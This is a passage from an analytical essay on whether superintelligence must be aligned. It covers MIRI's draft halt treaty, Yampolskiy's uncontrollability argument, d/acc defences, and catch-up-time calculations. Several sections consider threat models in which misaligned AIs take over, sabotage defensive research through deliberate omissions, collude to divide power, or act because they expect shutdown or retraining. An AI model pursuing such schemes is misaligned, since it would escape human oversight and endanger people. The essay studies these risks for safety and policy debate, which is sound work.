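The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with which Aguirre is affiliated, published its statement in October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), they included the AI pioneer Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

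A short statement leaves out how a ban would work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, supply the details in MIRI's draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The main limits apply to training:

- Governments ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a thousand times stricter than Aguirre's cap and slightly below what developers used for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025.
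- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, they need no permission.
- Governments also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models are already public, so nobody can stop people from using them, but large modifications take enough computation to be preventable.

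Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips running at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so they would need about two years to reach the banned level. The limit on clusters makes the limit on training enforceable, because someone with only 16 chips can't do much training in secret.

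These numbers would soon become inadequate if research continued. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, and that inspectors would have to watch correspondingly smaller clusters. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

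The coalition would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect, and could extend the ban to entirely different approaches to AI. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology could continue. The MIRI team thinks restricting research is normally a bad idea, but sees no other way to keep the halt effective. It thinks enforcement is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments could interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services.

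The halt has no fixed end date, and Scher and colleagues expect it could last for decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require that alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and that experts agree the methods work for superintelligence. They might also require strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. The United States and China could each veto changes to the limits, so the halt would continue unless both agreed to end it.

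The draft would rule out much of the early AI on which other plans rely. It would halt development before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research, so the enormous workforce of expert-level systems in Plan A would never exist. The draft acknowledges that such a workforce might solve alignment if developers were far more cautious than they are now. But early AGIs might be unable to solve the hardest problems, more capable ones would be more dangerous, and in either case people would need good reason to trust the results. Avoiding these risks would leave people doing alignment research with much weaker tools, which is one reason to expect a long halt.

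MIRI thus accepts most of the argument that it might seem to oppose. It accepts something close to P5, because it doesn't think defensive technology would be enough. It writes that no one, anywhere, can be allowed to build superintelligence "even once", which is the same demanding standard that makes P4 plausible. MIRI also expects superintelligence to come, since it says its measures should ensure that superintelligence is beneficial "when eventually developed". People would have to learn to align it first, and the treaty is meant to give them time. MIRI's dispute with the AI companies is therefore about timing, and it doesn't refute C2.

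The treaty might also fail before researchers finish. The authors acknowledge that a halt lasting as long as necessary "may not be practical". Governments could have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Alignment research done during the halt would then matter greatly, even though nobody had met the conditions for ending the halt.

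The Statement on Superintelligence goes further than C2 by making public support a separate condition from safety. The public might refuse even a superintelligence that scientists considered aligned. Scientific consensus might also be very hard to reach, because it would concern a system that nobody had yet built. If either condition were never met, the temporary ban would become permanent, and its supporters would need P4 to be false after all.

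Lifting a halt safely is a separate problem. Carlsmith points out that inspectors can't judge whether the next stage of development is safe without learning how it works. If some of them secretly work for a rival government, its hidden projects gain the same methods. Under MIRI's draft, developers would already have to show inspectors their training code and data for medium-sized runs, and the draft lists leaks and the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks. Those drawbacks may be tolerable while the permitted systems are weak. They would be far greater when the coalition was deciding whether to approve a superintelligence, because the secrets would then be the most valuable in the world.

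### If nobody can control a superintelligence

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, questions whether the conditions for lifting a ban could ever be met. Computer scientists usually check that a problem can be solved before they invest in it, and he says nobody has shown, even in principle, that people can control a highly capable AI. By control he means that humanity stays safely in charge while benefiting from an intelligence greater than its own. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that the problem has no solution. He argues that researchers can make AI safer but never completely safe, which he considers inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake. He regards confinement and off-switches as temporary measures at best.

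Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning against giving up in this way. Calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone could ever think of, so a single working design would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof that something is impossible from the mere admission that one can't see how to do it. Yampolskiy says he is aiming for a proof.

Even if he succeeds, complete control is a much stricter standard than alignment. An AI can be aligned even if nobody can prove it in advance or overpower the AI if it changes. General Motors might look after the fern because its executives loved ferns, even though the fern had no control over them. Showing that people could never enforce or guarantee alignment is therefore not enough to show that alignment is impossible. The lack of a guarantee is still serious, because a small chance of failure adds up if developers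 keep building new superintelligences.

Suppose, though, that alignment is impossible. P1 to P4 still imply that someone eventually builds superintelligence. It would be misaligned, and P5 implies that the result would be catastrophic. C2 remains true, but nobody could meet its condition. Anyone who believes that alignment is impossible but that humanity can still survive has to reject at least one premise.

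P4 is the obvious premise to reject, but doing so requires more of restraint than any other position discussed here. MIRI's halt can end when alignment research succeeds. If alignment is impossible, no discovery will make it safe to lift the halt, and restraint has to work against everyone for as long as people can build computers. Someone who believes alignment is impossible could reject P3 instead, because that belief is an excellent reason not to want superintelligence. But it deters only those who share it, and a claim about every possible design will be hard to prove to a government that thinks it has found an exception. Rejecting P5 would mean arguing that people could survive a misaligned superintelligence, which Yampolskiy's low opinion of confinement makes harder.

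Yampolskiy's paper doesn't clearly take any of these exits. He writes that as technology advances people will "eventually be forced to address that hardest case", which is close to C1. If the hardest case also has no solution, catastrophe follows unless someone stops the advance, or unless AI that is merely safer turns out to be safe enough. His argument therefore gives people a strong motive for permanent restraint but no reason to think it would work.

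People who are unsure whether alignment is possible can support a conditional ban without settling the question. If alignment is possible, researchers may eventually meet the conditions, and if it isn't, the ban continues. But people living under the ban might be unable to tell a very hard problem from an impossible one. After fifty years without success, they would face considerable pressure to relax the conditions.

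### Leaving the decision to a later generation

Aguirre's willingness to let humanity choose later suggests a reply to the objection that no ban lasts for ever. Restraint has to last only until a generation better placed to decide can take over. Its members might have a mature science of alignment, better institutions, more reliable inspection equipment and perhaps greater intelligence. They could build superintelligence, renew the restraint or give up on building it altogether. On this view P4 may well be true, but it has little bearing on present policy.

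This is a good reply to someone who infers "align superintelligence now" from "no restraint lasts for ever". It does not refute C2, because later generations would face the same condition if they chose to build superintelligence. It also assumes that restraint can last for about a generation, which Carlsmith doubts, though he supports serious efforts at restraint.

Carlsmith's main worry is progress in algorithms. He uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, he calculates, a rogue project with a tenth of the computation of a leader who had stopped would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause, since fewer people would work on AI and they would have fewer chips for experiments. But to be highly confident that no hidden research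 group existed, governments would need surveillance that he finds frightening in itself. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably sure of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and potentially for a good deal longer, but that hidden progress in algorithms could make a pause intended to last decades fail.

MIRI designed its research ban to address this problem, and if the ban worked, catch-up times would be much longer. The disagreement is over whether rival governments could enforce such a ban on each other. Carlsmith thinks that would be much harder than enforcing one at home, where a determined government can deter most people from illegal research.

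A better-placed generation might take decades to arrive. Carlsmith expects that enhancing biological brains, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would take more than a decade, because scientists first have to develop the methods and create the enhanced people, who then have to do the research at the speed of biological thought. Emulating human brains on computers would remove that speed limit, but he thinks the technology is still far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. AI could speed up both projects, though a halt as strict as MIRI's would limit how much it could help.

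Carlsmith also suspects that tool AI will replace less of what superintelligence could do than Aguirre hopes. He doesn't argue for this in detail, but Aguirre's best examples, such as AlphaFold, are successes in narrow fields and don't settle the matter. The answer affects how long restraint could last, because a country that cheated could gain whatever benefits tools can't provide. P3 would lose much of its force if tools supplied nearly all the benefits of superintelligence. But if they supplied only half, governments would have to keep giving up enormous benefits year after year, while each worried that a rival had started building superintelligence.

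For these reasons Carlsmith regards both a global pause and tool AI as useful way-stations. He thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, since permanently losing its main benefits could itself be catastrophic. More importantly, he doesn't expect the choice to be available, because restraint in practice will be too imperfect, which is P4 stated as a forecast. He gives specific reasons for doubting a halt of several decades, but his case against a permanent one rests mostly on the general point that permanent restraint takes permanent effort, which would be dangerous and hard to sustain.

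How far Carlsmith and the advocates of a halt disagree depends on when the generation better placed to decide arrives. If five more years of research would let present governments decide well, Carlsmith could support much of the same treaty, though he would want AI systems to do alignment research under it. If the decision has to wait for people not yet born, advocates need to show that governments can control ideas for decades as effectively as they might control chips.

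## The case that a prepared world could withstand a misaligned superintelligence

Some writers think people might survive a misaligned superintelligence even if bans and halts fail to prevent one. They reject P5, the premise that a misaligned superintelligence is catastrophic whatever defences exist. In their view, if early AI has already spent years repairing software, watching for new diseases and helping people recognise manipulation, a superintelligence might fail to take power, or might not try because it expected to fail.

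Carlsmith counts "hardening" the world as one part of safety progress because it leaves an AI with fewer ways to go rogue. He treats it as a supplement to work on the AI's motives. Someone who rejects P5 has to claim that hardening would be enough even if those motives were bad.

### Getting the defences built first

The best-known proposal of this kind is *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, describes it in *d/acc* as speeding up technology while favouring what helps people defend themselves over what helps them do harm. He also wants this defence to be decentralised, so that it doesn't depend on one government or company.

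Buterin applied the idea to the AI Futures Project's forecast *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are now. Yet the same scenario has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings. This is a good objection to the scenario's consistency, but it doesn't show that anyone would install the filters, and Buterin calls his own arguments speculative.

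Forethought focuses on the order in which capabilities arrive. Companies will usually build a valuable AI tool soon after it becomes feasible, so nobody can expect to bring one forward by decades. But when AI is improving quickly, a gain of a few months could be enough for a protective capability to arrive before the danger it counters. For example, laboratories could have good systems for screening orders of genetic material before AI makes dangerous viruses easier to create. People can speed up such tools by collecting training data, designing benchmarks, reserving computing power and preparing institutions to adopt them. A single organisation can do much of this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often takes wide agreement. Forethought includes automated alignment research among the tools to speed up, and doesn't offer them as a replacement for alignment.

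The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for defence in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to invest in *resilience*, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working, and to reject *nonproliferation*, limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation is unenforceable because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also think it would leave many applications relying on a few models, so that one flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would defend against misaligned AI mainly as one defends against criminals, by securing the systems and institutions that an attacker would have to get through.

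However, Narayanan and Kapoor offer less support for rejecting P5 than this suggests. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They concede that some of their preferred policies, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. Their recommendations are meant mainly for a world in which P1 is false or people remain in control of AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't establish that the same defences would stop a superintelligence.

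### Secure software

Buterin thinks cybersecurity will eventually favour the defender. An attacker who alone has an AI that is superhuman at finding bugs will find many, but if everyone has one, software developers can run it on their own code and fix the bugs before release. Developers might also use AI to *formally verify* a program, which means proving mathematically that it meets a specification. He expects bugs to remain in unimportant software and in programs whose purpose is too complicated to specify exactly, but he thinks the systems that keep people alive can avoid both problems. He also wants manufacturers to build critical hardware so that others can check it.

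His evidence for this trend is weak. It is a graph of bugs per thousand lines of code, based on a survey he had an AI research tool compile, and it assumes top-quality security practice. Narayanan and Kapoor point to Google, which added language models to its tools for testing open-source software and found potential security problems more effectively than with its older methods. This shows that AI helps defenders, but not whether it helps them more than it helps attackers.

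Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows a difficulty for defenders: finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. By late May 2026, only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers had a patch. Maintainers would have fixed more later, but an attacker with an equally good model could exploit flaws before they were patched. The project also gave defenders exclusive early access to the model, which is the most favourable condition for them. Nobody measured what attackers would have achieved with the same model, so the project did not test attack against defence.

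Better AI could shorten the delay by writing and testing patches as well as finding flaws. Organisations would still have to install the patches, and many hospitals and power companies run old equipment they can't easily replace. Buterin may therefore be right that the endgame is favourable, but it could still arrive too late.

### Protection against engineered disease

In biology, Buterin relies on measures that would work against many diseases at once. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light would clean indoor air. With cheap, constant testing, people would know within hours that they were infected, and sequencing machines would scan the environment for unfamiliar viruses. Better ways of strengthening the immune system would protect people who were exposed.

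He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, quick testing by three and even crude immune measures by one and a half. Together these multiply to 18, within his overall range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles from spreading. In a population without immunity, one person with measles is usually said to infect 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would bring that number to one or below, so outbreaks would shrink, but a 10-fold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and outbreaks would still grow unless some people were immune. His claim therefore holds only near the top of his range, and it assumes that nearly everyone adopts the measures.

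Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on controls over dangerous materials and equipment. They argue that information about biological weapons is already online, so restricting AI models removes little of the danger, and that controls which stop an ordinary terrorist will also stop one with an AI assistant. They reason about where controls work but don't measure how much AI helps each side. Their argument also applies poorly to a superintelligence, because governments designed these controls against people who have to get supplies from somebody else, and an AI that ran much of the industry might not have to.

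Buterin concedes that a biological war with a powerful AI would still be extremely dangerous. He aims to make it likely that any attack would at least partly fail, rather than to provide complete protection. An AI that already held a powerful position might then decide not to risk an attack. This deterrence depends on the AI having something to lose, so it would have less effect on one that expected its developers to shut it down or retrain it soon.

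### Institutions that resist manipulation

A misaligned AI might not need to overcome any physical defence if it could persuade people not to build one. To counter this, Buterin wants people to get their information from many separate sources, so that no single system can shape what everyone believes. He also wants each person to have a loyal AI running on their own device, so that anyone facing a superhuman persuader would have help from an analyst only slightly less capable than the persuader. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for suspicious links and false rumours.

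He doubts that everyone could have such protection soon, but thinks it may be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions. Forethought proposes related tools for checking facts and rating how truthful other AI systems are.

These plans depend on the personal AI being loyal. Kokotajlo (2025) replies, in his discussion thread *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that in the scenario nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone until it is too late. Defence of this kind reduces the alignment problem but doesn't avoid it, because people would still need to align an AI good enough to expose a superintelligence's tricks. That is probably easier than aligning the superintelligence.

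Yudkowsky objects in the same thread that defences tend to arrive late. He points to people who had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it. This is only one example, but governments also seem slow to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, the policy their own approach depends on.

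### Whether one gap is enough

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, makes a more general objection in the thread. Buterin answers each method of attack in the scenario, but a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people had thought of. Defenders have to protect every vital system, because an attacker can choose the weakest.

Suppose there are four independent routes to a catastrophe and defenders have a 95% chance of blocking each. The chance that they block all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Strong defenses on one route don't make up for weak ones on another. Secure servers, for example, do nothing to stop a virus that infects people. But defenders' odds improve when an attacker has to get through several barriers in turn. If each of three independent barriers stops half the attacks that reach it, only one attack in eight succeeds. Takeover may well require many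 steps, such as gaining money, acquiring equipment, staying hidden and defeating an army, and failure at any of them could expose the attempt.

The objection is strongest where a single successful attack would be decisive, as with a disease that could kill nearly everyone, and weaker where an attacker must get through several independent barriers. But the barriers may not be independent, since a superintelligence might defeat several at once by finding a flaw in widely used hardware or persuading the officials in charge of them.

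Kokotajlo also points out that societies protect themselves from murder mostly by finding murderers rather than by putting everyone in body armour, because complete protection isn't feasible. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" because a powerful AI could subvert a central security force and turn it against people. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is possible, but thinks that with superintelligence, people have to make sure the most powerful systems are aligned. He concedes that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, and that a conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario.

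### AI systems that check one another

Buterin's defences need many capable AIs controlled by different actors. He lists three preconditions for protecting whole populations. The misaligned AI must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, be able to disable other countries' defences at once by hacking, or dominate public information so completely that people stop trying to defend themselves. He therefore wants AI technology to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. The diffusion in P2 makes restraint harder in the main argument, but Buterin thinks it also prevents one actor from getting so far ahead that defence becomes hopeless.

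A balance is easier to keep if progress is steady. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin says that if every AI's capability grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the others stays constant, but if the growth rate itself rises, a small lead widens. A project six months ahead of its rival is twice as capable if capability doubles every six months. If the doubling time falls to one month, a six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable.

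Kokotajlo thinks defenders probably could not overcome a six-month lead. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answers that building physical defences and taking over the world would both take years, so being six months behind might not matter. The disagreement depends on whether factories and equipment limit the attacker as much as the defender. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to put a company more than three months behind.

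The defenders' tools might also come from the misaligned AI itself. Demski argues that if the best systems all belong to one group with the same aims, they could decline to develop an important defence or produce a poor version. Davidson suggests that a company could check for this by asking its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and having human experts make a separate list. If the AI missed excellent ideas, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train against it.

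Kokotajlo expects the signs to be too ambiguous. An AI could run many impressive projects and leave out the few that would stop it, and its managers would disagree about whether the omissions were suspicious. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thinks a company united in wanting these defences could still have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepts that this differs from the situation he had in mind, in which the leadership trusts the AI. The defence is much stronger if people assume from the start that their best systems may be deceiving them.

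Even rivalry among AIs may not protect people. Finnveden warns that several misaligned systems could agree to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. GideonF, a participant in the thread, replies that one of them might do better by helping people against the others in exchange for, say, 80% of the resources. *The Polarity Problem* similarly compares people to small states, which can have influence in a coalition of stronger ones. But small states can usually tell whether an ally has kept a promise. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, argues that ordinary humans could neither verify nor enforce a superintelligence's promise, and that the superintelligence would betray them once they were no longer useful.

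### "Need SI-agent to stop SI-agent"

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith writes that people should aim never to let a single AI gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. They would do this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each system. A superintelligence might have such an advantage over today's world, but nobody will build one until later, and people can change the world in the meantime.

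Even a prepared world might need superintelligent agents to defend itself. Carlsmith uses the name "Need SI-agent to stop SI-agent" for the claim that only another superintelligent agent can prevent a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. He finds it plausible because people might need a superintelligent agent to repel a superintelligent hacker, supervise an assistant whose behaviour they couldn't understand, or oppose an army run by AI.

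But Carlsmith doesn't think the claim is clearly true. Some of the protection might come from superintelligent systems that aren't agents, or from tools whose important properties people can verify for themselves. In some fields, defence may be so much easier than attack that a weaker defender can win. People could contribute too, especially if scientists learn to emulate human brains on computers. A barely superintelligent agent might also be far easier to stop than a much more capable one. Still, he writes that reliance on other AI agents seems "worryingly hard to avoid" if AI development continues.

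If the claim is true, no defense built only from people, tools and early AI can stop the first misaligned superintelligent agent from taking over. Defenders would need superintelligent agents of their own. If those agents were aligned, people would already have done what C2 requires, and if they were misaligned, people would be relying on them to restrain one another.

Under that arrangement, agents strong enough to restrain one another may also be strong enough to defeat humanity together. Carlsmith notes that they wouldn't necessarily coordinate, since they might have no private way to communicate. He thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against somewhat superhuman AIs but looks difficult against highly superintelligent ones. The agents might not need to plan together. During a war, many could seize power separately because each saw the same opportunity, or one could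 begin a revolt and the others join it for a share of the gains. People would have a better chance if the attempts came months apart and they could regain control after each. Otherwise their survival would depend on what the agents wanted, and so on whether the agents were aligned.

Even if superintelligence must eventually be aligned, earlier defences might still stop weaker AIs, which could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they wrote the book's story about AIs not far beyond human ability partly to make this point.

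### How long a defence would have to hold

As stated, P5 would be false if people could contain a single misaligned superintelligence for the weeks or months it might take to shut it down. But one success wouldn't remove the need for alignment, because P1 to P3 imply that more capable systems would follow and that more actors would build them. If each misaligned superintelligence had an independent 1% chance of breaking through, people would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them. Their chances would be better if they learned from each attempt, and worse if later systems were more capable, as P1 suggests.

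The defences block the argument's conclusion only if they hold for as long as anyone can build a misaligned superintelligence, including one far stronger than the first. Constant effort alone won't be enough, because the chance of failure has to keep falling, as it must for permanent restraint.

Some defences might work against a misaligned superintelligence without improving as fast as it does. A correct proof that a program can't be broken into remains correct however intelligent the attacker becomes, although Ruthenis warns that a superintelligence might exploit mistakes in the software that checks the proof, or in people's understanding of what it proves. Air filters would also keep removing particles, whatever designed the particles. To counter persuasion, however, defenders need to keep improving their own AI, because an analyst that can expose current tricks may miss new ones. The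 same is probably true of detecting hidden plans and fighting wars. At some point, the defenders' AI would itself be superintelligent.

The defences also need people to maintain them. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* questions whether people in 2200 would still follow Buterin's principles, since incentives often shape culture. A few ideas, such as religions, markets and democracy, have lasted for centuries, but it is difficult to create another on purpose. Buterin doesn't claim that his defences would last for ever. He also favours slowing superintelligence, and thinks it would be less risky if it arrived in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. His case is strongest while the most dangerous systems are only somewhat more capable than the defenders' own. To reject C2 on these grounds, someone would have to show that every vital defence can either be made to work regardless of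 the attacker's ability or keep up with that ability without using superintelligent agents.

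## How quickly the ability to build superintelligence would spread

Restraint and defence both get harder as more actors become able to build a superintelligence. P2 is only the claim that this ability spreads, but the strength of the argument depends heavily on how fast and how far it spreads. If a second government gained the ability thirty years after the first, P2 would be true but would add little to the argument. If any university could build a superintelligence after five years, nobody could monitor them all.

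### What makes building cheaper

Better chips give a developer more computation for each dollar. *Algorithmic progress* means better methods, which reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Most estimates of it also include improvements in training data. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and a conservative figure for algorithms is 3-fold a year. Spending on AI hardware has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. That growth doesn't belong in a calculation about developers who trail the leaders, because it helps the leaders stay ahead and doesn't make a given level of performance cheaper to reach.

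Cheaper chips and better algorithms together cut the price of a given capability about 4.5-fold a year. If the first superintelligence cost $100 billion to train, the price at that rate would fall to $100 million after 4.6 years and to $100,000 after 9.2. The starting figure is invented and the rate may not last, but extrapolating it suggests that the ability would spread within a decade or two.

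Better methods help only the people who know them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think the best methods now reach other developers mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers' own techniques change the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61, and concludes that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 61 equals about four years of progress, though a single leak could eliminate that lead. Plan A would deliberately give up this protection by making all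 AI research public, and would rely on control of the chips instead.

An actor can also skip training by getting a finished model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or train it further without paying for the original training.

### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to explain why falling costs do more than let weaker actors catch up with stronger ones. An actor spends *i* dollars on training. The price of chips determines how many operations that buys, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and the quality of the algorithms determines how well the resulting AI performs, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Performance is therefore *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), and both functions improve every year.

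The spending needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, so more actors can afford it. The paper calls this the *access effect*. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance achievable with a given budget also rises, which is the *performance effect*. Everyone benefits from this, including whoever is already ahead.

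The paper follows a frontier company, a smaller company and an individual over time. At first none of them can build a model with some new capability. After one round of improvements the frontier company can, after another the smaller company can too, and eventually so can the individual. By then the frontier company has a much stronger model. Leaders therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first and have some time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Anthropic's Project Glasswing relied on such an interval.

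Leading AI developers have widened their lead by spending more. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, anyone with a constant budget falls further behind, even though they can do more each year than they could the year before.

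The gap shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the richest companies have little left to gain and everyone else has caught up. A halt deliberately creates such a ceiling. The leaders stop training stronger models and so give up the performance effect, while anyone outside the halt still benefits from the access effect. The leaders might stay ahead indefinitely under open competition, but their lead starts to shrink once they pause.

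### Catch-up time

How fast it runs out is easy to calculate if algorithms improve at a steady rate. Suppose the leaders stop at a level of capability that took *R* operations to reach, and a smaller project can afford only *A* operations. The project has to wait until better algorithms have cut the requirement from *R* to *A*. If the requirement halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it is *R* × 2^(−*t*/*h*). Setting this equal to *A* and solving for *t* gives the *catch-up time*:

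*t* = *h* × log₂(*R*/*A*)

Carlsmith's figures for a rogue project follow from this formula with a halving time of 8 months. With 10% of the frontier's computation, *R*/*A* is 10 and log₂(10) is about 3.32, so the wait is 26.6 months, or 2.2 years. With 1%, the logarithm and the wait both double. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, and for research ten times slower, where each halving takes ten times as long.

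| Yearly fall in required computation | Halving time | Catch-up with 10% | Catch-up with 1% | With 10%, research slowed tenfold | With 1%, research slowed tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 22 years | 44 years |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 21 years | 42 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 13 years | 26 years |
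| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 1.1 years | 5.6 years | 11 years |

Because the wait depends on the logarithm of a project's computing power, taking away its chips helps less than one might expect. Removing 90% of a hidden project's chips would delay it by only 2.2 years at the 8-month rate, and by about 7 months at the fastest rate in the table. Halving the speed of algorithmic progress would double the whole wait. A government that could do either to a rival should usually choose to slow algorithmic progress, and the case for this is stronger the further behind the rival already is. This is the best argument for including a research ban in MIRI's draft treaty, although such a ban would be unpleasant and hard to enforce.

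A tenfold slowdown might be realistic for an isolated project. The formula treats better algorithms as coming from outside the project, as they do when thousands of researchers publish their work. During a strict halt, a hidden project would have to make most of the discoveries itself, with few people and few chips. But Carlsmith also mentions that AI systems may soon do much of the research. A hidden project with good enough models could then make up for its lack of people, though it would still be short of chips.

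A project that matches a paused frontier could also still be far from superintelligence, if the leaders stopped well short of it. Suppose that, with the methods known when the leaders paused, superintelligence would take 1,000 times as much computation as the paused frontier did. A project with 10% of the frontier's computation would then need the requirement to fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes 8.9 years if it halves every 8 months. A project with 1% would need 11.1 years. Nobody knows the real multiple, and if superintelligence needs an idea that nobody has had yet, then no multiple is right. But the further the leaders are from superintelligence when they stop, the longer other projects would need to reach it. MIRI's treaty would stop the leaders below the level that companies had reached by 2025, while Plan A would stop them at the level of the greatest human experts, where the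 remaining distance could be small.

### How fast algorithms improve

Carlsmith's figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose estimate is the starting point for most later work. The paper used a statistical model of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports its result as a halving of the required computation every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. For a project with a tenth of the frontier's computation, that interval corresponds to a catch-up time of 1.2 to 4 years. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

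Two newer estimates appeared in December 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to deal with the problem that a test of AI ability is usually too hard for old models or too easy for new ones. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* in this way:

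*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. A comparison of Meta's Llama models that shared a training recipe but differed in size gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very uncertain because the three Llama families give different values of *k*, and the resulting estimates range from no progress to a 50-fold fall each year.

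MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies a more direct method to models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them, and draws a line through them to measure how fast the required computation fell. The median line gives a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60-fold. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

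The high figures deserve some suspicion. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that each trend line rests on only a few models and that some give ridiculous results, such as 30,000-fold a year. A single pair of models can produce such a result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would come to 244 million-fold a year.

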